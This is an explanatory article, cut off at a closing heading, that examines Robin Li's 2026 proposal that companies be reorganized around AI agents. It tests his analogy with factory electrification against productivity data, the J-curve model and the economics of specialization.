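# Robin Li's "intelligent organization": the claim that companies must be redesigned around AI

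## What did Robin Li say at Baidu World 2026?

Robin Li, the founder of the Chinese technology company Baidu, proposed the "intelligent organization" (智能组织) on 12 November 2026 in Beijing, in the opening speech of Baidu World, the company's yearly conference. The conference's theme was "the next act, intelligent organization". Li uses the term for a company in which people and AI agents divide work task by task, in place of today's hierarchy of fixed posts. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, with limited human direction.

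Li is also Baidu's chairman and chief executive. The company started as a search engine and listed on the Nasdaq in 2005, according to *李彦宏，穿越“奥德赛时期”* (老编聊科技, 2026). *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society* (Campbell, 2026), an interview for TIME, describes Baidu's turn from search to a "full-stack" AI business. That business includes AI chips, cloud computing, the ERNIE (文心) family of models, agents and driverless taxis. Advertising still brings in much of the revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, online marketing accounted for 13.1 billion of Baidu's 31.3 billion yuan, according to *李彦宏，最新发声* (可, 2026), a critical report for National Business Daily.

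Much of the coverage of the speech comes from a single text. *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”，判断AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua's website (新华网), matches 财经网's *百度世界2026：李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”，判断AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026) almost word for word. The image captions in the 财经网 version are labeled "main press release", so the shared wording is probably Baidu's own, and the two reports count as one source. Reporters who wrote their own accounts add some less flattering material, including what Li said about Baidu's mistakes.

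### The argument

Li began his case by telling the audience that, over the past year, heads of companies in finance, manufacturing and energy had asked why they were spending more and more on tokens while revenue and profit failed to rise. Some firms that had pushed their staff to use as many tokens as possible were now holding budgets down. A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, often a word or part of a word, and vendors usually charge by the token for both input and output. An agent that calls the model at each of twenty steps therefore runs up twenty charges for one task, whether or not the task was worth doing.

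Li's complaint that individual gains from AI do not reach company profits has some support outside Baidu. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, 80% said AI had made their own work more efficient, but only 37% said it had added to their company's operating profit. About a fifth said running costs, particularly for tokens, limited how much AI their company used. These figures are based on respondents' impressions, not audited accounts, and are reported in 财新网's *财报公告* (2026), a sponsored article about Baidu's results.

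Li explained the gap by analogy with the industrial age, saying that companies have replaced the motor but have not redesigned the factory around it. In this analogy, AI is the new electricity and the intelligent organization is the new factory building, where production happens. Li said that no company becomes more competitive overnight by using a few AI tools. 红星资本局's *百度李彦宏最新判断：人工智能的下一幕是智能组织* (2026) described a shift from asking how strong a model is to asking whether an organization can absorb it. Li wanted companies to be rebuilt around agents working in sales, customer service, research and operations, rather than using agents only as personal aids for employees.

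第一财经's *百度李彦宏：AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026) quoted Li as saying that between 2016 and 2026 AI became a technology stack of its own, with four layers made up of chips, cloud, models and agents. Li placed energy upstream of the stack and organizational ability downstream. He described organizational ability as an AI-native system, different from the bureaucratic hierarchy (科层制) that prevails today. He argued that productivity will rise sharply and the economy will speed up only once such a system is in place.

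科层制 is the usual Chinese term for what the sociologist Max Weber called bureaucracy, an organization that runs on written rules, ranks and a specialized division of labor. Each person has set duties and reports up a fixed line. *AI时代组织如何进化* (零态LT, 2026), a column that favors Baidu, cites an early diagram of this structure, the 1855 organization chart of the New York and Erie Railroad, which looks like a tree with a department on every branch. The structure is stable and scales, but coordination is slow because work that crosses several branches has to wait at each one, and decisions slow down as they move up the ranks.

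Yang Yuanqing, the chairman and chief executive of the computer maker Lenovo, joined Li on stage and took a different view of the token bill. Yang had recently met executives of large international companies who thought it wrong to calculate returns so early in a revolutionary technology, because a firm may not yet know where the new productivity will appear. 魏 and 鲁 (2026) report in *百度要建AI新工厂*, written for Beijing Business Today, that Yang himself also advised companies to get in, explore, and use plenty of tokens. Li blames the shape of the company for poor returns, while Yang's answer is largely that it is too soon to judge. Both explanations are consistent with high bills and flat profit at first, so today's disappointing results cannot show which is right. Later, returns should improve under the old organization chart as companies find good uses if they mainly need time, but stay poor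 until the chart changes if Li is right.

### Three principles and three opportunities

The speech offered three rules for building such a company, which Li called the principles of organizational evolution.

- **Break job boundaries.** The post was the basic unit of work in the industrial age and the task is the unit now, so a company should become a network of tasks.
- **Store tacit knowledge.** Know-how that exists only in employees' heads is individual ability, and it becomes organizational intelligence once someone writes it down and puts it on a company platform where others can use it.
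- **Design closed loops.** Li gave this one as a formula, "measurable + looping = continuous evolution": give a process an objective measure of success, and AI can repeat the work and improve it round after round.

According to 零态LT, the first rule means that managers should start with the result a task needs, then decide which steps an agent can carry out and which need a person's judgment, without considering the existing list of posts. Li expects jobs to converge on two broad kinds, builders who make new things and sellers who win people's trust, but he does not expect jobs to disappear.

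The three rules depend on one another more than the list suggests. One person can take over a task that used to pass through several departments only if that person, or the agent, has access to what those departments know. A member of the team behind DuMate (百度搭子), Baidu's general-purpose office agent, said at the conference that job boundaries often come from how knowledge and experience flow, and not entirely from limits of ability. According to 钛媒体's *李彦宏：不仅是预言家，还是先行者*, a column full of praise for Li, the speaker had been researching quantum computing half a year earlier and now covered product, development and project management at once. Stored knowledge also goes stale, so it needs something like the third rule to correct it.

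Li then named three opportunities for companies that make the change: asset-light operation, a new competitive moat, and the creation and discovery of new markets. This is the least developed part of the published argument, and the press text lists all three in half a sentence. The moat, a lasting advantage over competitors, gets the most support because Li tied it to the second principle: rivals cannot copy, poach or buy an ability that belongs to the organization as a whole. The closest thing to an explanation of asset-light operation comes from 零态LT, which argued that a team with agents can do more work than its headcount suggests, so the business can grow with less hiring. The press text does not explain the opportunity in new markets.

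Li gave specific examples of what had gone wrong at Baidu. When large language models first became popular, many of its engineers took open-source models and trained them further on examples from their own departments (supervised fine-tuning). The results looked good until the next generation of general models overtook them. Baidu then told business departments to stop training models and gave the work to one specialist team. 可 reported a similar problem with agents, where departments followed different technical trends, resources were scattered, and the success rate of each effort fell. Baidu now asks teams at a monthly meeting to do fewer things. Li told Yang that a company cannot rely too heavily on change from below, however keen its staff are, because someone has to decide for the whole organization where people should step in and where AI should do the work. Yang wanted change from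 both directions, with leaders setting limits and staff free to experiment within them.

These remarks qualify the picture of a loose network of tasks. Li wants to remove the boundaries between employees' jobs, but decisions about which models to train and which agents to pursue have become more centralized at Baidu. 可 noted the contrast with 2024, when Li had compared making an agent to making a website in the PC era and expected low barriers to produce a flourishing ecosystem. Low barriers suit a platform that wants outside developers, but inside one large company they also make it easy for six teams to build the same thing.

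### The working vocabulary

The rest of Baidu's argument relies on four more terms. To see how they fit together, suppose a furniture retailer wants agents to handle complaints about late deliveries.

The *workspace* is where the team keeps its shared files, context and agents. In this example, it would hold order records, past complaints and notes on which carriers tend to be late. Without it, each employee would have to explain the business to the agent from scratch.

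A *skill* is a package of instructions, examples and sometimes code that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. For example, the retailer's best complaints clerk might know that customers who have already waited once want a firm date more than a discount. Once this knowledge is written into a skill, with a few sample replies, every colleague and agent on the team can use it.

The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and checks. It lets the agent look up an order, stops it from refunding more than a set sum without approval, and keeps a record of what it did. With a poor harness, the same model can do much less useful work and cause more damage.

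A *loop* is a cycle in which an agent or a person does the work, scores it against a measure, corrects the method and does it again. The retailer might count how many customers complain a second time, look at the replies that failed, and revise the skill before the next batch. The choice of measure matters because a team that counts only closed complaints may close them without solving the customers' problems.

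Baidu extends the word "harness" from a single agent to the whole company. 紫牛新闻's *如何让AI推进智能组织建设* (2026) reports that at a forum on the same day, Baidu vice president Chen Yang listed four obstacles: AI does not understand the organization's context, it cannot get into business processes, experience is hard to retain, and abilities are hard to copy from one team to another. Chen proposed an "organizational harness" made up of workspaces, business systems that agents can operate, stored skills, and arrangements for deploying all this across the company. The loops run on top of this harness. He Junjie, Baidu's head of human resources, told the same forum that most of the past year's benefit had stayed at the level of "personal AI", and that companies should organize around tasks instead of job positions.

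### How the idea grew

The 2026 theme echoes Baidu World 2016, where Li said that the next act after the mobile internet was artificial intelligence. According to DoNews' *百度世界2026，李彦宏讲了一件所有CEO都关注的事*, the theme that year was "AI is the new Electricity". The 2026 factory metaphor extends that comparison and offers an answer to why a decade of AI has not shown up in most companies' profits.

The organizational part of the idea is more recent. In November 2025, according to Pandaily's *Baidu's Robin Li* (2025), Li argued that intelligence stops being a cost and becomes productivity once a company "internalizes" AI as a native capability. The uses Li named then were replacing repetitive work, providing unlimited productive capacity and going beyond the limits of human understanding. None required a different kind of company. A leak reported in DoNews' headline list *李彦宏* suggests that by February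 2026, Li's own goals for the year included internalizing AI within the organization.

In May 2026, at Baidu's developer conference Create, Li spoke about "self-evolution" in agents, individuals and organizations (TechNode, 2026). He said agents would check their own results, correct errors and improve. Individuals would become what he called super-individuals, because the smallest productive unit in a company, previously the team, could now be one person with a fleet of agents. Organizations would grow flatter, with each manager overseeing more people directly, and management would move from supervision toward agreeing on goals and delegating authority. Li also said that the hardest part for companies had shifted from deploying AI to joining up data, workflows and systems so that AI could work in a verifiable closed loop.

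In the same speech, Li introduced daily active agents (DAA), the number of agents doing work on a given day, modeled on the daily active users that internet companies count. Li objected that token counts measure input and cost rather than output and value. Li predicted that DAA worldwide could pass 10 billion. By November, Baidu was using DAA as its main evidence about itself, citing a rise from 5,000 to 37,000 agents in a year. Li's objection to tokens partly applies to DAA too, because companies also pay for active agents, and an agent can be active without producing a result. Baidu reports completed tasks alongside DAA.

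The third principle mostly restates the May speech, and the first extends the idea of the super-individual from one person to the whole company. Storing employees' know-how is the newer element, with no clear forerunner in the May speech as TechNode reported it. 零态LT and 钛媒体 both present the sequence from 2016 to 2026 as a single line of thought. 可 instead describes Li as trying each year to define the industry's next stage, with "applications are here" in 2024, "emergent effects" in 2025 and the intelligent organization in 2026. Both readings fit the record, because Li's phrases change with the conference season while his concern with getting AI into actual work stays fairly constant.

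Li repeated the idea on 17 November, five days after the Beijing speech, at the APEC CEO summit in Shenzhen. *亚太潮涌｜李彦宏：智能组织建设有三原则* (李, 2026), a China Youth Daily report, records a milder wording of the principles: employees would use AI to complete more tasks across posts, companies would turn experience and tacit knowledge into digital assets, and people and several agents would together form closed workflows that keep accumulating data and improving. This version omits the network of tasks that replaces the hierarchy and the objective measure that came first in the Beijing formula. Both omissions make the proposal easier to accept, but leaving out the measure also makes it untestable, since a workflow can accumulate data indefinitely without anyone knowing whether it has improved. Li's examples in Shenzhen were closer to ordinary industrial optimization: scheduling quay cranes and planning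 container loads at the port of Qingdao, where conventional algorithms already did well, and restocking decisions in retail.

### What Baidu has to gain

财新网's *百度李彦宏：企业应围绕AI重新设计组织形态* (2026), a Caixin news report, says Baidu stresses how AI will remake companies because it is pushing AI agents and looking for more users. The launches at the event support this explanation. Baidu introduced a marketplace for model tokens called 词元所, a preview of its ERNIE 5.5 Flash model and two models for particular applications, a cloud computing system that links 1,024 AI chips, and upgrades to four agents, including DuMate and Famou (伐谋), which is for industrial optimization. It also opened DuMate's harness to outside developers.

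A customer that followed Li's advice could buy agents, models, cloud computing and chips from Baidu, since each depends on the next. In the speech, Li predicted that inference (running models, as opposed to training them) would become the main long-term source of demand for AI chips as agents spread. According to the sponsored article on 财新网, as customers hand more of their core business to AI that runs continuously, Baidu can seek long-term repeat purchases of models and services, not just one-off orders for computing power.

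The token marketplace is a little at odds with all this, because Li had dismissed tokens as a measure of cost in May and Baidu opened an exchange for trading them in November. Li justified the exchange by saying that new models had appeared almost daily in the first nine months of the year, that the same model sold at different prices from suppliers of uneven quality, and that buyers did not trust what they were getting. The exchange compares a model's "fingerprint" with that of the genuine model, tests its performance and gives each supplier a credit rating. In its first month, by Baidu's count, it grew to more than 700 billion tokens a day. If Li is right about the quality of supply, companies have run up some of those puzzling token bills by buying bad tokens, which is a simpler explanation than how they are organized.

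Baidu's interest as a seller does not make Li's argument false, and Baidu would also earn money from token use in badly organized companies. But the factory comparison is convenient for a vendor because it shifts the blame for poor returns from the product to the customer. If a customer reorganizes and still sees no profit, the vendor can always tell it to reorganize further. Only a measure fixed in advance, as Li's third principle requires, would guard against that.

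Baidu could use help selling the software that an intelligent organization would run on, which has yet to show growth comparable to its business of renting out computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, according to the sponsored article, revenue from Baidu's core AI business rose 37% from a year earlier to 13.2 billion yuan. Within that, revenue from cloud infrastructure for AI rose 94% to 8.2 billion. By subtraction, revenue from the rest of the AI business fell from roughly 5.4 billion yuan to 5 billion. One quarter earlier, 可 reported, revenue from AI applications had grown by 3%.

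## Is the comparison with factory electrification sound?

Li's line about changing the motor but keeping the old factory refers to a real episode. American factories probably began using electric motors in 1883, but manufacturing productivity did not start growing rapidly until after the First World War. The economist Paul David made the delay famous in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which used it to help explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Others now apply it to AI. In June 2026 testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026) argued that electricity made a different kind of factory possible only where manufacturers were willing to redesign.

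### From one steam engine to a motor on each machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs the change from reports by engineers and factory owners of the time. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines, so the whole factory stopped if it broke. The engine turned steel or iron line shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these to shorter shafts, and from there to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft, even if that didn't suit the order of the work. The whole system turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and turning the shafts took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

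The first electric factories replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. In 1895 a visitor to a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found motors in the basement next to the old engines, one of them driving 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. This is the stage Li has in mind. The switch helped where power had to come from a distant river or where a plant needed only a little power, but in large plants steam usually remained cheaper.

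From the 1890s, some manufacturers adopted group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and short shaft. A department could now work overtime without turning the shafts in the rest of the plant. Group drive also allowed new building shapes. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with workshops in six wings, which belts from a single engine could hardly have served. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost.

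The last step, unit drive, gave each machine its own motor. It often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet its machine's peak demand, while the machines in a group rarely all peaked at once. But it let manufacturers arrange machines in the order work passed through them, and move one without disturbing the others. With no shafts overhead, cranes could carry material anywhere in the plant. The US Government Printing Office added forty presses without expanding its floor area.

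In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, wrote, based on manufacturers' reports, that running machinery on electric power often raised output by 20 or 30% without adding floor space, machines or workers. These were early adopters' estimates and are probably too high, but even half that gain would far exceed the saving on coal.

Devine's figures for US manufacturing make the delay visible:

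| Year | Electric share of power for driving machines | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, the share of factory power supplied by electric motors rose from almost nothing to more than half, but output per hour grew by only about 1.2% a year. Over the next ten years it grew by about 5.6% a year. If motors alone had raised productivity, much of the gain should have come before 1919. This delay is the best evidence for Li's comparison.

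### Why the change took forty years

Part of the delay came from habit, since manufacturers at first saw electricity only as a way to bring power to the factory door. But owners also had good reasons to wait. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive. Electricity was also hard to buy. In 1909, factories generated their own power for 64% of their motor capacity, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57% of it.

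David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that replacing a plant that still worked was usually unprofitable. The real price of electricity from utilities fell substantially only after 1914–17, and the strong investment climate of the 1920s then gave firms a reason to build new plants. Group drive still had defenders in 1926.

Suppliers helped factories switch to unit drive. The gains did not come automatically, so in 1905 the power company Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free. Like Baidu today, it stood to profit if customers reorganized, but its advice was still good.

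David and Wright also qualify the idea that electrification produced the boom of the 1920s. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the labor and capital used, grew less than 1% a year in manufacturing for about three decades, then more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which points to causes that affected nearly every factory. Electricity was one, and expensive labor was another. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and real hourly industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about hiring, and fewer workers left. Ford's assembly line, automated handling of materials and continuous chemical processes spread in the same years, and not all of these needed electricity.

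The history supports a weaker claim than Li's. Factories had to change their layout to get the full benefit of electricity. But they did so as power became cheap, toolmakers redesigned their machines and labor became expensive, so nobody can say how much the new layout would have achieved alone.

The redesign of factories also differed from the one Li recommends. Devine describes workshops that became more specialized and machine tools that did a narrower range of work. David and Wright think unit drive gave individual workers more room to specialize and to use their own judgment. Li, by contrast, wants to remove the boundaries between jobs. Electrification is a good reason to expect some redesign to be worthwhile, but it isn't evidence that a company should replace jobs with a network of tasks.

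### The productivity J-curve

Economists have since turned the electrification story into a general model. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) describes general purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Steam, electricity and computers are the usual examples, and the paper argues that AI is another. To use such a technology well, firms have to train people, rewrite procedures and build new software around it. This work creates valuable assets, but most of them never appear in company accounts or national statistics. Productivity therefore looks lower than it is while firms do the work, and higher than it is once the work starts to raise output.

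A hypothetical furniture retailer has 100 people handling 1,000 orders a day. It moves ten employees off orders for two years to redesign how it deals with deliveries and complaints, and the new process then raises output by 8%.

| | Staff on orders | Staff on redesign | Orders a day | Recorded orders per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 90 | 10 | 900 | 9 |
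| Year 3 onward | 100 | 0 | 1,080 | 10.8 |

Recorded productivity falls by 10% and later jumps by 20%, but both figures are misleading. In the first two years, employees work as well as before, but a tenth of their effort goes into redesigning the process, which isn't counted as output. In the third year, more than half of the jump comes from ten people returning to their old work, and the rest comes from the redesign. The retailer gave up 100 orders a day for two years and now gains 80 a day, so it will take two and a half years of those gains to break even.

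For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write the error in measured productivity growth as follows, adding up the result over each kind of capital:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

z is the price of a unit of visible investment, such as a computer, and λ is what that unit is worth to the firm once installed, including the hidden work that goes with it. The ratio λ/z is 1 if there is no hidden work. The second term is visible investment as a share of output. The third is the growth rate of that investment minus the growth rate of the capital stock.

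Suppose every dollar spent on AI systems comes with three dollars of unrecorded training and redesign, so that λ/z is 4. If AI spending is 2% of output and grows by 30% a year while capital grows by 5%, the error is 3 × 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.015, so official figures understate productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points. If AI spending later levels off while capital keeps growing by 5%, the third term turns negative, and official figures overstate growth by 0.3 percentage points. In the long run, when investment and capital grow at the same rate, the error disappears.

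Because λ is not observed directly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated it from the stock market, reasoning that investors pay for hidden assets even if accountants do not list them. They found that each dollar of recorded research and development was associated with roughly $1.90 to $3 of market value. After adjusting for hidden assets, they estimated that US productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017, mainly because of software. They judged the effect of AI at that time to be "small but growing".

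This method is risky to use now. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT launched. If investors have overpaid for these shares, the method would count the excess as hidden capital.

The larger problem for Li's argument is that the model explains a dip but doesn't guarantee a recovery, because it assumes that hidden investments are worth what they cost. The retailer's first two years would have looked the same if its redesign had failed. The historical figures are also an imperfect example. Output per unit of capital in US manufacturing halved between 1879 and 1919 and then recovered, which looks like a J, but more than half of the fall came before 1899, when factories had hardly any electric drive.

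### Has AI failed to bring the expected gains?

Li's premise is about economic benefit in general, and much of the best evidence on it comes from the United States. As of mid-2026, that evidence mostly supports Li. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity growth mostly began before the current wave of AI, and they report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

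The boom in building data centers can hide how small the gains from using AI have been. Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, puts spending on data centers and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP. In a simulation with one of the Federal Reserve's economic models, the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, because Furman assumed that imports made up three quarters of the extra investment. Adding the stock market boom brought the total to about 0.6%. The simulation leaves out productivity gains from AI, so both effects come from extra spending and would exist even if no company had got useful work out of an agent. Furman believes a small productivity increase has begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

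The costs of the transition are easier to see. In a May 2026 post on Liberty Street Economics, New York Fed economists applied the J-curve to AI and pointed out that demand from AI firms was already raising input prices and that consumers were starting to pay more for electronics.

In a July interview for 第一财经's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), Furman roughly estimated that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total to US productivity since 2019. Over that period, US output per hour grew by an average of 2.1% a year, or about 14% altogether. Furman thought that perhaps 10% of firms had worked out how to use AI and were gaining a lot, while most had barely begun. Some others had become less productive for now because they had hired people to explore AI but had not yet seen results.

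Li compares companies that adopt AI without reorganizing to factories that installed electric motors in their old buildings. But if most firms hardly use AI, the way they are organized cannot be the main reason that national productivity has gained so little.

Some economists are more optimistic. In February 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported a Stanford AI economist's view that US productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the J-curve's "harvest phase". Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, disagreed in the 第一财经 article. Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment, and Mihov calculated that the growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from higher total factor productivity (TFP). Using data up to that point in 2026, he found that TFP was falling.

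Later figures look better. *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (Times of Oman, 2026) reported the first estimate for that quarter, an annualized rise of 3.6% in output per hour. On 8 December the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised this to 4.9%, the fastest quarter since 2020. Quarterly figures vary a lot, so longer averages are more useful. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. The average since 1947 is 2.2%, so the US has so far returned to its normal postwar rate. In manufacturing, where electrification had a great effect, growth since 2019 has been only 0.3% a year.

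Li's premise therefore holds for the US economy, though less firmly at the end of 2026 than in the summer. It is harder to judge for the companies he was addressing, because these figures do not cover China and measure output per hour instead of profit.

### Where the comparison may fail

A company can give every employee an AI agent in a week, while a manufacturer in 1910 had to wait for a building to wear out. If old buildings caused much of the delay in electrification, AI should pay off far sooner, and a long wait would suggest a problem other than organization. But retraining people and rewriting procedures also takes time. Computers needed no new buildings, yet they were slow to raise productivity. In 1987, roughly two decades into the computer era, the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

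Fast-changing software also creates a problem that factory owners had to a lesser degree. A plant laid out for unit drive could serve for decades. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times more efficient each year, so a workflow designed around one model's limits may soon be out of date. Baidu learned this when new general models outperformed the ones its departments had trained. Defenders of redesign can reply that companies should redesign the parts that will outlast any particular model, such as who may approve a refund or where the company keeps its records. This is sensible, but more cautious than rebuilding the whole company.

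A more basic doubt is whether companies need to be redesigned for agents at all. Electric motors could not allow a new factory layout while the belts remained, but an agent can use the same software, read the same documents and answer the same queue of requests as an employee. Steam power is a precedent for a technology that was useful without a redesign. In Devine's account of American factories, manufacturers who replaced water wheels with steam engines kept much the same system of shafts and belts, and made far smaller changes to factory design than electrification later brought. They bought steam engines because these cost less or could run where, and when, rivers could not supply the power. This does not fit the rule proposed in a DoNews column, that the benefits of a new source of power generally arrive after a delay, beginning with the steam engine.

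The best reply is that AI saves little time when the bottleneck is elsewhere. Suppose a customer's complaint takes ten days to settle, one for writing the answer and nine for waiting while departments approve it. An agent that writes instantly saves one day, and to save more, the company has to change the approvals. The DoNews column argues that the time employees save goes into cross-department coordination, approvals and repeated checks. The column favors Baidu and offers little evidence, but the arithmetic is right wherever most of the delay is waiting. Still, cutting two approvals is a much smaller reform than abolishing fixed posts, and a company could try it first.

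Disappointing results may also have simpler causes. AI may cost too much, make too many mistakes or be used for the wrong tasks. Cost held back electricity as well. Wengenroth (1993) notes in *How They Won the Market* that motors could hardly compete with established steam engines on energy costs, so they had to offer something that steam could not easily do. The same argument is Li's best answer on token bills. If an agent only does old work slightly more cheaply, its price determines whether it is worth using, but if it makes a better process possible, the price matters less. S. M. Vauclain, who ran the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the old shafts and belts.

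Agents' mistakes are harder to blame on how a company is organized. If an employee has to check everything an agent writes, checking can take as long as the original work. A well-run company can limit this by checking only work where a mistake would be serious, but a more reliable model would also reduce the checking, without any change to the organization. Furman, however, thinks businesses use only a small part of what current models can do, so waiting for better ones cannot be the whole answer.

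As for unsuitable tasks, DoNews reports that an executive at a large Chinese company complained in August that firms were using AI for routine chores but not in their core business. Li could fairly reply that choosing the right tasks is part of organizing a company well, but this defines "organization" so broadly that almost any failure of AI counts as a failure to organize. A company can move an agent from writing minutes to planning deliveries without becoming a new kind of company.

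Researchers cannot use national statistics to separate these explanations, because prices, reliability and working methods are all changing in the same years, much as cheap power, new machines and higher wages arrived together in the 1920s. Separating them requires comparing individual firms that use similar AI but organize work differently.

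## What changes when work is organized by task instead of by job?

Under Li's first principle, breaking job boundaries, managers plan work from the result they need instead of from the existing posts. Suppose the furniture retailer wants customers to be able to change a delivery date on its website. It would take four steps:

1. Define the result. Customers can move a delivery themselves, and phone calls about dates fall by half.
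2. Divide the work into tasks, such as finding out how late each carrier accepts changes, setting a deadline for customers, designing the page, writing the code and testing it.
3. Give each task to an agent or a person. An agent can read the carriers' terms and write most of the code. A person decides whether someone who has already moved a delivery twice may move it again.
4. Name one person who answers for the whole, including what the agents did. If the page double-books the vans, that person has to put it right.

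Accounts of Li's principle focus on the first three steps. The economist He Fan came closest to addressing the fourth at Baidu's forum, where he said that managers would stop assigning tasks and instead design processes, make judgments and take responsibility, 紫牛新闻 reported. 零态LT adds that a company has to set each agent's permissions and decide how to judge its work.

Organizing work by task could lead to two different kinds of company. Employees might each take on more kinds of task with AI's help, until one person can handle a request from start to finish. Or they might keep their specialties and move between temporary teams as tasks come up. *AI 时代，公司的「新厂房」长什么样？* (2026), from the technology site ifanr, seems to describe the second kind when it calls the traditional company "solid" and the intelligent organization "liquid", a network that gathers and disperses around goals. Most of Baidu's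 own examples are of people doing more kinds of work, which is riskier because it gives up some of the benefits of specialization.

### The economics of specialization

Economists have long treated specialization as a main source of wealth, and Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* with it. Smith argued that the size of the market limits how far specialization can go. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, first published in 1992, Becker and Murphy (1994) instead attribute the limit to the cost of coordinating specialists, which rises with their number.

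In their model, a product is finished only when every one of its tasks is done. A team of n workers divides the tasks equally, so in a larger team each worker does fewer kinds of task and has more time to get good at each one. In the paper's main example, output per worker before coordination costs is

B = A × H^γ × n^θ

H is general knowledge, γ is how much that knowledge helps people learn particular skills, θ is how much output rises with time spent learning a task, and A is a constant. If θ were zero, nobody would gain by specializing.

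Coordination costs per worker, C, also rise with n. Specialists misinform one another, hold up colleagues who depend on them, and have more reason to shirk when their share of the output is small. Each worker is left with B(H, n) − C(n), and the best team size is the one at which a slight increase would raise B and C by the same amount.

Becker and Murphy illustrate this with pediatricians. A pediatrician who treated only one disease would know more about it, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several such doctors. Most pediatricians therefore stay general, though some specialize in liver disease or cancer, where the extra knowledge is worth the extra visits.

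AI could change both B and C. Suppose that each worker's net output in a team of n people is 10√n − 2.5(n − 1). Someone working alone produces 10. In a team of four, each worker produces 20 and loses 7.5 to coordination, which leaves 12.5. In a team of nine, each produces 30 but loses 20, which leaves 10, the same as working alone. The best team size here is four, and the table shows the best size under three assumptions about AI.

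| Effect of AI | Best team size | Net output per worker at that size | Net output if the team stays at four |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Everyone's output before coordination rises by half | 9 | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| Coordination becomes a third cheaper | 9 | 16.7 | 15.0 |
| Generalists gain most: output before coordination rises 60% for someone alone, 13% in a team of four | 2 | 16.5 | 15.1 |

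AI makes smaller teams better only if it helps generalists more than specialists. AI that helps everyone equally, or that makes it easier for specialists to work together, is a reason to specialize further. The two effects can largely cancel out. If AI helped generalists most and also reduced the effort of coordination by a third, the best team size in this example would be three, almost the same as before.

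Historical evidence favors more specialization. Becker and Murphy report that at most 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with more than 75% of American physicians by the late twentieth. They attribute this to the growth of knowledge, which made it worthwhile to study a narrower field in more depth. If AI acts like another large increase in general knowledge, jobs should become narrower, as they did in electrified factories.

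The case for the opposite result is that AI supplies the specialized knowledge. *How AI Could End the Division of Labor* (2026), an article from Peking University HSBC Business School, argues that companies divided work up because one person can know only so much, and that this reason weakens once AI can act as both specialist and generalist. The retailer's delivery planner, for example, no longer needs to learn a programming language to change a web page. This argument is plausible for tasks where an agent's work is good enough and the planner can tell whether it is, but much less plausible for the liver specialist's work.

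In the invented figures, when AI helps generalists most, adopting it takes a team of four from 12.5 to 15.1, and shrinking the team to two adds only another 1.4. A company that adopts AI and reorganizes at the same time sees the combined rise, and may credit all of it to the reorganization.

A company organized as a network of tasks would need another way to do the coordinating that ranks of managers do now. According to ifanr, Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, and the venture capitalist Roelof Botha argued in a March 2026 essay that hierarchy is essentially a way to route information. One manager can supervise only about three to eight people, so a growing company has to add ranks. Dorsey wants an AI system to track the company's work, resources and customers, and use that information to help coordinate tasks. ifanr says that companies that tried earlier to do without ranks,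 such as Spotify with its small squads and the shoe retailer Zappos, which abolished managers' titles, returned to hierarchy once they had more than a few hundred people.

### Working time and waiting time

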